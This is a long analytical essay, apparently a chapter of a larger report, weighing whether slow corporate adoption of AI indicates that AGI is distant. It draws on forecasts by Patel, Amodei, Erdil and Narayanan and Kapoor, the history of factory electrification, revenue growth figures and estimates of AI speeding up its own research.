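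Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who disputes the argument that new technologies take a long time to enter the economy. Byrnes replies that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants enter it immediately, and he expects AGI to be able to do whatever they do. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system much more independent than a chatbot, able to do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, carrying out research and learning new skills. Such a system would not have to wait for a company to run a pilot.

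Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Companies regularly take on strangers, although hiring is slow and risky.
2. An AI with a capable person's abilities would be easier to take on than a stranger.
3. So if such an AI existed, companies would quickly be using it everywhere.
4. They are not.
5. So no such AI exists, and what is missing is ability.

The claim that AI workers would be easier to take on than people is the most doubtful. Companies have long experience of hiring people, with standard contracts, a payroll, references to check and managers who know what to do with a newcomer. They may still have to work out who answers for an AI worker's mistakes and which customer records it may see. A flaw missed when vetting an AI model would also appear in every copy, whereas a bad recruit is only one person. A bank could reasonably spend longer deciding whether to adopt a model than hiring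 a clerk.

Skilled immigrants do not always start work immediately either. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait a long time for a licence to operate, though her skills have not changed.

These objections explain some delays, but not slow adoption everywhere. A ten-person design studio has no procurement committee, and many people would start companies staffed by AI if they could. AGI as Byrnes describes it could start them itself. If a system with a capable person's full range of abilities had been on sale for a year, somebody would have been using it to run much of a business, and competitors would have noticed. The argument therefore shows that AGI did not exist in 2025.

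### From absence to a date

Hardly anyone in the debate claims that AGI already exists. Byrnes says it does not, and so do the heads of some of the companies trying to build it.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, disagreed with Patel on his podcast. They argued that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if the technology itself stopped improving, because developers could collect training data for one task after another. Patel replied that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. The hiring comparison is useful in this dispute, which is about how much work existing models could do if companies made the effort.

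Slow adoption is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. No hospital employs a medical student as a surgeon, whether she is one year from qualifying or six. Similarly, companies in 2025 would not have handed whole jobs to AI whether AGI was going to arrive in 2028 or 2045, because the systems on sale were not yet good enough. To estimate a date, Patel also needs a premise about how quickly AI will gain the missing abilities.

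### Five to ten years for continual learning

He considers continual learning the most important ability. He compares writing instructions for a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the notes become.

In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. He gave the same odds that by 2028 an AI would handle his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts. In December he expected developers to release something they called continual learning during 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

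He expects a long wait partly because he sees no obvious way to build continuous learning into current language models. He also points out that developers pay for practice environments in which models rehearse tasks such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. He argues that developers would not need to teach these skills in advance if they expected their models to be able to learn them on the job soon.

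A dinner conversation persuaded Patel that this kind of training could not cover most jobs. A biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image recognition was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel agreed, but did not think it would be worthwhile. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small judgements to make. Nobody will build a training programme for every one of them, whereas a new lab assistant would learn them all from a few corrections.

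His last reason is that he has been wrong before. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers have repeatedly solved what he thought was the last big problem, but each time most of the work has still needed people, and he expects this to continue.

Only that last reason depends on how businesses use AI, and it gives grounds to expect more surprises but not to estimate how long they will take to overcome. The others concern how models learn and how developers train them. Most of Patel's case for five to ten years would therefore stand without any pilots or surveys, and the pilots could not support that estimate without his view of how models learn.

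The practice environments are also weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A developer whose customers want help with spreadsheets this year has good reason to train its model to use them, even if it expects to have a model in three years that can learn by itself. Patel accepts that teaching common tools once is efficient, but thinks people underestimate how much of any job is specific to one company.

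Patel's forecast was less sceptical than the title of his June essay might suggest. He thought a dangerous superintelligence by 2028 was plausible enough to justify preparing for it. Developers had been increasing the computing power they used for training more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. Patel thought limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this growth from continuing after 2030, so the chance of AGI in any given year should then fall sharply. He therefore thought AGI had a real chance of arriving this decade, but could take much longer if it did not.

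### Amodei's two exponentials

In February 2026, Patel put the hiring argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that the models' capabilities and their use in the economy were both growing exponentially, each multiplying by a roughly constant factor every year, with use lagging behind capabilities. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

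His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can set it up as easily at a large company as at a start-up, but individual enthusiasts and young start-ups take up such products many months before a large food company does. The legal department there has to approve the contract, and the security team has to check the software. Senior managers who know little about AI have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using Claude Code.

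This is better evidence of deployment lag than most complaints about slow companies, because the start-up and the food company can buy the same product in the same month, so the model's abilities can't explain all of the difference between them. They may explain some of it, since big companies tend to have more old code, where He and colleagues measured smaller gains from AI.

The example also shows how short the lag can be. A delay of many months explains why a food company trails a start-up, but not why AI had automated so little outside software more than three years after ChatGPT came out. Amodei explains part of that much as Patel does, saying that deployment was held up because models could not yet operate a computer reliably. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter, but he thought reliability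 still had to improve.

When Patel complained about people who talk as if AGI were basically here and only slow adoption hid it, Amodei answered, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." Patel accepted that a large company's procedures would cause a slight slowdown. Their main remaining disagreement was about how soon the missing abilities would arrive.

Amodei gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five years later at most. If his hunch is right, AI companies could first earn trillions between about 2027 and 2034.

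A forecast that allows for so much delay is hard to test against business data, because disappointing sales in 2029 would be compatible with it. Amodei offers a clearer test of whether the technology has arrived, saying that if the geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

Patel asked why, if Amodei believed this, Anthropic was not buying every data centre it could get. Amodei answered that a developer has to commit to buying computing power a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing from the end of 2027 and its revenue was only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. A company that was right about the technology could still fail if it misjudged customer demand by a year. This is a good reason for caution, but it also means that Anthropic's spending does not prove that it is confident in Amodei's dates.

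Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells Claude Code, so he benefits if customers believe that only paperwork is keeping them from large gains. But he also gave an estimate that is less helpful to sales, putting the overall speed-up from AI coding tools at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

### Can AI do without learning on the job?

Amodei's more important disagreement with Patel is over whether continual learning has to come first. Models can already learn within a single session from the material they are given. That material can run to a million tokens (word fragments), which might take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thinks this ability, combined with broader training, may be enough for his country of geniuses, and will at least be enough to earn AI companies trillions of dollars. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or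 two.

He cited programming as evidence. Engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude has not spent a year at the company, because it can read the code and quickly learn much of what a new colleague would need months to pick up. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because so much of their knowledge is written down. A video editor learns a presenter's unwritten tastes by working with him. He doubted that AI would change the world hugely unless it could learn as it worked.

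Patel's point about written knowledge is strong, and it limits how far anyone can generalise from software. It also suggests that some companies could get better results from AI by writing more down, as the logistics firm in the Stanford cases did when its experts explained thousands of mistakes. It is uncertain whether that works for a video editor's job. By February Patel rated models seven out of ten at finding good clips, up from five for his text tasks the previous June, but he was still hiring people because he could not coach a model from seven to ten.

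Amodei also disputed what the practice environments show. He said developers want to train models on tasks varied enough that they become good at tasks outside their training, rather than to cover every skill. He had seen this happen with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on text from across the web. When he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, although it had never been trained on that exact task. If training on office tasks works the same way, the macrophage problem becomes easier, since a model might learn to read a new laboratory's slides from a few examples.

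Neither Patel nor Amodei had decisive evidence. Models had improved for years without learning from their users. Patel could cite the lack of such learning, and Amodei could cite the improvement.

### How far revenue is from wages

Patel also compares AI companies' revenue with what people earn. He argued in December 2025 that customers would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on AGI, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. AI developers' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", which he took as proof of how much less capable the models were.

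A gap of four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, is too large. OpenAI's revenue run rate for 2025 was over $20 billion, according to its chief financial officer in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* by Sherwood News (2026). Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's had reached $9 billion to $10 billion. Ten thousand times their combined $30 billion would be $300 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Wages of $30 trillion were 1,000 times the combined revenue, a gap of three orders of magnitude.

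The gap is still enormous after the correction, so the correction does not support the claim that AGI has already arrived. But it does affect extrapolations, because if revenue triples every year, growing by an extra factor of ten takes about two years.

The gap then narrowed quickly in 2026, if press reports are right:

| Run rate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6 billion | over $20 billion | nearly $70 billion (September, unnamed sources) |
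| Anthropic | $1 billion | $9–10 billion | over $65 billion (end of July, one unnamed source) |

The OpenAI figure for 2026 comes from Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), and the Anthropic figure comes from Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Both need some caution. In mid-August, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion. A jump to nearly $70 billion in six or seven weeks suggests that the two OpenAI figures may not measure the same things.

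If the reports are accurate, the two developers had a combined revenue run rate of about $135 billion, four and a half times the figure at the end of 2025. In December 2025 Patel had expected models to start earning hundreds of billions by 2030, and these two developers were most of the way to $200 billion more than three years before then. He had also written that models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", but by revenue, the measure he chose, they became useful faster than he had predicted.

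If revenue starts at *R* and multiplies by *g* every year, it reaches a target *T* after log(*T*/*R*) / log(*g*) years. From $135 billion:

| Target | Doubling every year | Tripling every year | Tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| $2 trillion | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| $10 trillion | 6.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
| $20 trillion | 7.2 years | 4.5 years | 2.2 years |

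The growth rate matters much more than the target. Doubling the target from $10 trillion to $20 trillion adds a year at most, whereas slowing from tenfold growth to doubling adds more than four years.

Nobody knows which growth rate to use. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and Amodei guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but it sped up. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in early July, gives its growth as an annualised 8,400%, or 85-fold, which would take Anthropic's revenue past world output in 2028. That can't happen without a transformed economy, and the figure presumably comes from a few exceptional months. Going from $10 billion in January to $65 billion at the end of July is equivalent to growing about 25-fold in a year, which is much less than 85-fold but still faster than in 2024 or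 2025.

The target is also uncertain, because AI companies would not necessarily earn what the workers had earned. If several developers sold AI that could do everything a clerk on $50,000 a year does, competition might bring the price down to $5,000 a year. At that discount, AI could do work that now costs $20 trillion and bring in only $2 trillion, though customers would probably buy more work at the lower price. Developers could also earn trillions before AGI exists, as Amodei expects, by selling systems that are very good at a few valuable jobs. Revenue far below the wage bill was good evidence that AGI did not exist in 2025, but the year in which revenue reaches $10 trillion would not show when AGI arrived.

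### Erdil's twenty years

In a 2025 essay, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made a more careful attempt to use revenue to estimate when AI would fully automate remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. This is close to what most forecasters mean by AGI, though it leaves out physical jobs.

He began with what those workers earn. About 60% of America's output goes to workers, and 46% of American wages go to jobs that people could do from home, which gives $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

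Erdil measured the AI industry by the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips most developers buy. If that revenue kept growing by the same factor every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown linearly, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic and chose a projection between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

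A company would need seven doublings to grow from about $156 billion to $20 trillion, which would take seven years at one doubling a year. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate then fell by 30% after each one, the doublings would take roughly 1, 1.4, 2, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, or about 26 years in total. Erdil's own median was about 20 years, and he put the chance of full automation within ten years at around 30%.

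He expected a slowdown because of the history of the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, rising from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Allowing for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since.

Erdil also made an argument based on hardware instead of sales. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together do as many calculations per second as about four million human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, their combined computing power would pass that of all human brains within 20 years.

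He also noticed that the industry was earning about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, roughly the world's output per person. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had improved enormously. All the growth in revenue had come from adding chips. He took this as a sign that better models were not yet much more productive than ordinary workers. But competition could also keep revenue per chip flat, if developers passed each improvement on to customers as lower prices.

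In a conversation from around the same time, Erdil and Barnett discussed how he had been wrong. In November 2023 he had expected the leading developers to need about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By 2025, $100 billion for OpenAI before the end of the decade no longer looked implausible to him. He said this had taught him more than the models' progress in mathematics, and his estimate for an AI able to do any remote job fell from about 40 years to about 30. (The essay's 20 years is for a similar milestone, so his estimates are evidently approximate.)

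Erdil was at least consistent. If low revenue is evidence that AGI is far off, unexpectedly high revenue is evidence that it is nearer, so the reported figures for 2026 should shorten his forecast again, though they don't refute it. He said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue at least doubled every year for eight years, and one remarkable year doesn't show that it will. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times before their growth collapsed, and Anthropic's has doubled about nine times since the end of 2023.

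His forecast also assumes that AI has to spread through the economy before it can greatly speed up its own development. If AI could automate AI research first, revenue would be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because AI would improve greatly before sales rose. He gave about a 10% chance that AI would speed up its own development tenfold over the next decade.

### Treating business results as the better test

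One reader who commented on Erdil's essay was more sceptical and rejected his measure altogether, objecting that Nvidia's revenue shows how much money people are putting into AI, not what they get out of it. The reader preferred to ask whether AI had measurably automated any work or made workers more productive, and had found very little evidence that it had. In one study of customer support, AI helped new employees but seemed to lower the quality of the best ones' work. The reader added that if the gain so far is zero, extending the trend would mean that full automation never comes. The reader meant this to show that extending trends without an explanation is a mistake, and the same objection applies to extrapolating from failed pilots.

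Nvidia's customers may be buying chips for demand that never appears. AI developers' revenue is a better measure of demand than Nvidia's sales, because it comes from people who have tried the product or at least want to. But some of those customers are paying for experiments that fail, so developers' revenue doesn't measure benefits either.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, favour tidy problems with clear solutions because the answers have to be marked, preferably by computer. An office manager deals with missing information, colleagues who disagree and changing goals, so a model could score very well on benchmarks and still be unable to do that job. This is a sensible reason to prefer business results as evidence. Wiblin counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts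 to measure it that he found were odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café and shop managed by AI.

Company returns depend partly on how well AI handles messy work, but they also change for reasons unrelated to the model. The café experiment is more informative about progress towards AGI than the profit survey, because the experimenters can put a new model in charge of the same shop and see whether it does better.

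In September 2025 Storm combined the 95% figure with GPT-5's errors, but the dates don't support treating them as signs of the same failure. The NANDA researchers finished collecting data before OpenAI released GPT-5, so none of the failed pilots used it, and the two are at most evidence about different generations of models.

80,000 Hours reports that after a year of growing scepticism about short timelines, many experts suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an explosion in AI capability was imminent. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, by Wiblin's account, reversed his view two months later. Surveys of company profits cannot explain the change, since the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect from AI fell slightly from 2025 to 2026.

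## The case that AI can advance while companies adopt it slowly

Some very useful technologies took decades to raise the output of the businesses that bought them. The example economists know best is the electrification of American factories, which people often cite in response to the argument that slow adoption of AI is a sign that the technology is weak.

### Four decades of factory electrification

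In the 1880s a large factory usually ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion from the shaft down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers replaced this arrangement between 1880 and 1930 with electric motors that each drove a single machine.

Factories and homes were slow to adopt electricity. The electric lamp dates from 1879 and the first central power stations from about 1881. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that around 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Electricity's share of factory power was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies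 and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

The gain in productivity came later still. For about three decades, manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital had grown less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

At first, many owners connected electric motors to their old shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so builders could put up light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. A manager could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

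An owner with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to switch to electricity quickly. Suppose the mill cost $100,000 a year to run, and an electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run but $400,000 to build. At 8% interest, the new building would cost another $32,000 a year, so switching would lose the owner $12,000 a year. Once the old mill wore out, he would have to pay for a new building anyway, and the electric one would be the better choice even if motors had not improved.

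Old buildings explain only part of the delay. David and Wright point out that electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914. Higher wages also gave owners more reason to invest in anything that saved labour. After 1920, when the United States had closed off mass immigration from Europe, an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. A sceptic about AI can fairly cite the fall in power prices, since factory owners were partly waiting for the technology itself to improve.

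The comparison has other weaknesses. Historians study the electric motor because it succeeded, and plenty of failed inventions also spread slowly at first. Nobody in 1900 doubted that a motor could turn a lathe. According to the extracts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* by Pethokoukis (2023), David thought the advantages of the new factories were clear in principle, and that the delay came from working out the details for many kinds of plant and training enough architects and engineers. With AI, people disagree about whether the system can do the job at all. The history therefore shows that a capable technology can go largely unused for a long time, but not that AI is such a technology.

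The comparison with electricity suggests that 2025 was early to judge corporate AI adoption. The NANDA researchers stopped collecting data about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, which is like judging the adoption of electricity in 1882, the same length of time after the first electric lamp. AI should spread faster than electricity did because companies already have computers and internet connections, but two and a half years is still a short time.

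### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

David was trying to explain a puzzle about computers that the economist Robert Solow had described: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987. American productivity growth did pick up in the 1990s, but here too, both habits and technology had improved by then. Companies had learned to use computers better, and they also had the web, which did not exist when Solow wrote.

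*The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, offered a more precise explanation. A company that adopts a technology with many uses has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and adapt its software. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later. But accountants and government statisticians mostly don't count its results, such as a better procedure, as assets, although they do count a new machine.

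Suppose a company has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 of goods a year. In years 1 and 2 it takes ten of them off production to prepare for AI by tidying records, rewriting procedures and training colleagues. In year 3 everyone returns to production, and each produces 6% more than before.

| Year | Goods produced | Work on procedures and training | Total | Goods per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
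| 0 | $10.0 million | none | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.6 million | none | $10.6 million | $106,000 |

The employees produced $10 million of value every year until year 3, when they produced 6% more, and part of that 6% was only a return on the $2 million of preparation. A statistician who counts only the goods will report a 10% fall in productivity in year 1 and a rise of nearly 18% in year 3. This error is first negative and then positive, so it looks like a J on a chart.

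The J-curve explains how disappointing figures can come before success, but it doesn't make success likely. The table assumes that the preparation was worth its cost. If the new procedures turned out to be useless, the company would still produce $9 million of goods in years 1 and 2, and nobody reading its accounts in year 2 could tell whether the preparation had worked.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson try to estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, the difference may reflect the value of its procedures and trained staff. The method assumes that share prices are right, which is doubtful during a boom. It would therefore be hard to use on AI companies or their customers during an AI boom, when it would be most useful.

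Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the hidden assets that go with earlier technology had substantial effects on productivity estimates, larger for software than for hardware. Counting the assets that go with computers and software, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore missed roughly 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over those 13 years. The researchers described the effects of AI at the time as small but growing. They also mention a rival explanation for weak productivity, that the promise of the new technology is unfounded.

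### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They argue that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Although they call AI "normal", they compare it to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

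They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Developers turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and governments adapt their structures and laws. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. One of their examples of how slow the last stage can be is air traffic control, where controllers still use mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

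They also separate deployment from diffusion in their September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A developer can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not change how those people work. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use of the thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

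Narayanan makes a similar point about work in World Bank conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and business use has grown since.

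Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that many people became more interested in their essay after being disappointed by GPT-5. They forecast that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a weak new model is not evidence for their view. They add that a breakthrough the next day would not be evidence against it. Stalled pilots fit their forecast whatever the date of AGI, so their argument does not support citing those pilots as evidence that AGI will arrive late.

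Narayanan and Kapoor's view still has some bearing on when AGI will arrive. They think researchers make progress partly by learning from products in real use. If they are right, slow adoption also slows research, since a developer whose customers never let AI run a project for a month learns little about how such projects go wrong. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a developer builds superintelligence in a relatively isolated laboratory.

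#### Would anyone notice AGI?

*AGI is not a milestone*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, argues that no single event will make AGI's arrival obvious, as the explosion did for the Manhattan Project's bomb. A developer might announce AGI, but the next day companies would still have the same products to build, staff to train and rules to follow.

They also object to definitions such as OpenAI's, which require AI to outperform people at their work. Whether a system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run experiments on patients. If society refuses, as they think it should, the system can't do the job, however capable it is. They conclude that nobody will know whether AI can automate most work until it is in use almost everywhere.

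This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's claim that everyone in Washington would know if his country of geniuses existed. It also makes adoption harder to use as evidence, because slow adoption would then delay when people recognize AGI even if it did not delay AGI itself. But some tests would reveal a great deal about a system's abilities long before most firms had bought it. For example, a hospital could let an AI system plan experiments and have a doctor approve each one, and a company can give a system and a temporary worker the same task.

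### An AI that does its own integration

The main reason to doubt that AI will follow the pattern of electricity is that an AI system, unlike a dynamo, might be able to redesign the workplace around itself. It could connect itself to the company's records, write the new procedures and explain them to the staff. Patel's and Byrnes's comparison with hiring depends on this difference.

How much time such a system would save depends on what causes the delay. The large companies in the NANDA research took at least nine months to go from pilot to full implementation. Suppose five of those months went to connecting data, changing procedures and training, and four to security review, legal approval and waiting for next year's budget. A system that did the five months of work in a week would cut the total to a little over four months. The total would fall further only if managers and lawyers changed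 their requirements for approval.

New companies could get around slow adoption at large ones. A start-up staffed mostly by AI has no old procedures to rewrite and no committee to persuade, so it could compete with a large company that was still reviewing contracts. This seems plausible in software or design, but it is harder in banking or medicine, where a new company needs the same licences as an old one.

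Narayanan and Kapoor say they are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents could be drop-in replacements for workers, letting companies skip careful testing and integration. They argue that many of the limits on AI come from law, regulation and the need for human oversight, so a better-designed system wouldn't remove them. They add that AI often speeds up work that wasn't the bottleneck. In a lawsuit, for instance, neither side gains much if both can produce twice as many documents.

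Some of the evidence for the normal-technology argument also supports Patel's view. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". Chollet's reason is that AI still can't work without supervision. A company that keeps its translators for that reason is responding to a limit in what AI can do, not adopting it slowly. Delays that would remain even if AI could work unsupervised are stronger evidence for the normal-technology argument.

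Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they might be wrong if AI undergoes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In *AGI is not a milestone* they accept that this may be possible and call for ways to detect it early. In the September 2025 guide they said their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, because the obstacles outside the system would remain. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened, and they thought the field was nowhere near it.

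By July 2026 the condition had moved from the footnote to the main claim. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He published the talk in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He was not alarmed by the possibility, and the talk's outline includes the heading "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". Still, readers can no longer take the framework as a claim about what would happen after such a discontinuity.

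### AI research inside the laboratories

Many forecasts of early AGI hardly depend on adoption by ordinary companies. In these forecasts, an AI developer's staff use AI to write code and run experiments, so they finish the next model sooner. That model helps them more, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and the faster research eventually produces the abilities that AGI still needs. *AI 2027* is one such forecast. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* that "we might soon be able to build" a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

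An AI laboratory that uses its own model avoids the delays of a corporate pilot. It doesn't have to buy the model, vet a supplier, wait for the product launch or prove a financial return before adopting it. Its staff understand AI and want to use it, and much of their work is code, which they can test automatically.

Suppose a new generation of models now takes a year, and each generation doubles the speed of research. Three generations would take 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 months in total instead of 36. If four months of each generation are training runs that nobody can shorten, the three would take 12, 8 and 6 months, or 26 in total. That is still faster than 36 months, but training would soon take up most of each generation's time, and no later generation could take less than four months.

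Narayanan and Kapoor list several such limits, including computing power, cost, and data that researchers can gather only from people and the physical world. They also suspect that researchers crowd around popular ideas, and AI might only help them do so faster. A system could also be very good at AI research and still be unable to run an accounts department. Faster research makes AGI come sooner only if more research of this kind can supply the missing abilities.

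#### Anthropic's figures about itself

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work.

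Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to decide which work Claude had led, and a company that sells a programming agent has reason to advertise how much it relies on the agent. But Anthropic also reports, less flatteringly, that it finds no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

The figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If AI takes over a share *s* of the researchers' time and does that part *k* times as fast, the whole of the work speeds up by a factor of

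1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

| Share of the time AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Even if the 26% took no time, the researchers would work only 1.4 times as fast. The 80% of code doesn't belong in the 80% row, because writing code is only part of research. If staff used to spend a third of their time writing code and AI now does 80% of that, AI has taken over about 27% of their time. People also have to check what the AI produces, which reduces the gain further. In February, Amodei estimated the overall speed-up from coding tools at 15% to 20%.

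In this model, most of the acceleration comes late. Raising AI's share of the work from nothing to 26% barely changes the speed, while raising it from 80% to 95% can multiply the speed by up to four. The lack of a doubling by autumn 2026 is therefore evidence that a runaway process had not begun, but much weaker evidence that one would not begin later. At the rate of increase Anthropic reports, Claude would lead more than half of the work by February 2027, though two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

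Evidence from ordinary companies is relevant to this route if it comes from software development. Demirer and colleagues found a bottleneck in testing and review among developers on GitHub. An AI laboratory faces the same bottleneck and must also wait for computing power. A law firm's decision to give up on a contract tool doesn't provide comparable evidence.

### Money as the remaining link

AI laboratories can make progress without other companies' enthusiasm, but they need money for computing power, so slow adoption could still delay AGI.

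Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results, as reported by Tom's Hardware. That was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres account for most of the growth.

These four companies can pay for much of this spending from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing. A disappointing year for AI pilots would not force them to stop, although their shareholders might want them to. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it spends more than it earns. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company expected to burn through $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029. That forecast predates the jump in OpenAI's reported revenue in 2026, so the actual amount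 may be quite different. The $115 billion equals about two months of the four companies' planned spending for 2026, which suggests that OpenAI needs a wealthy backer and that such a backer could cover the amount.

A developer also has to order computing power before it knows how much customers will buy. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, expects $150 billion next year, and commits to spending $120 billion on computing. It will be $20 billion short if its revenue only doubles, and $70 billion short if the growth comes a year late. Amodei has warned that a delay of this kind could lead to bankruptcy, and gives that as his reason for limiting Anthropic's purchases.

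Fear of slow adoption can reduce research even before any customer cancels. Anthropic buys less computing power than it would if it were sure of its sales, so it presumably runs fewer experiments, though nobody outside the company can say how many fewer.

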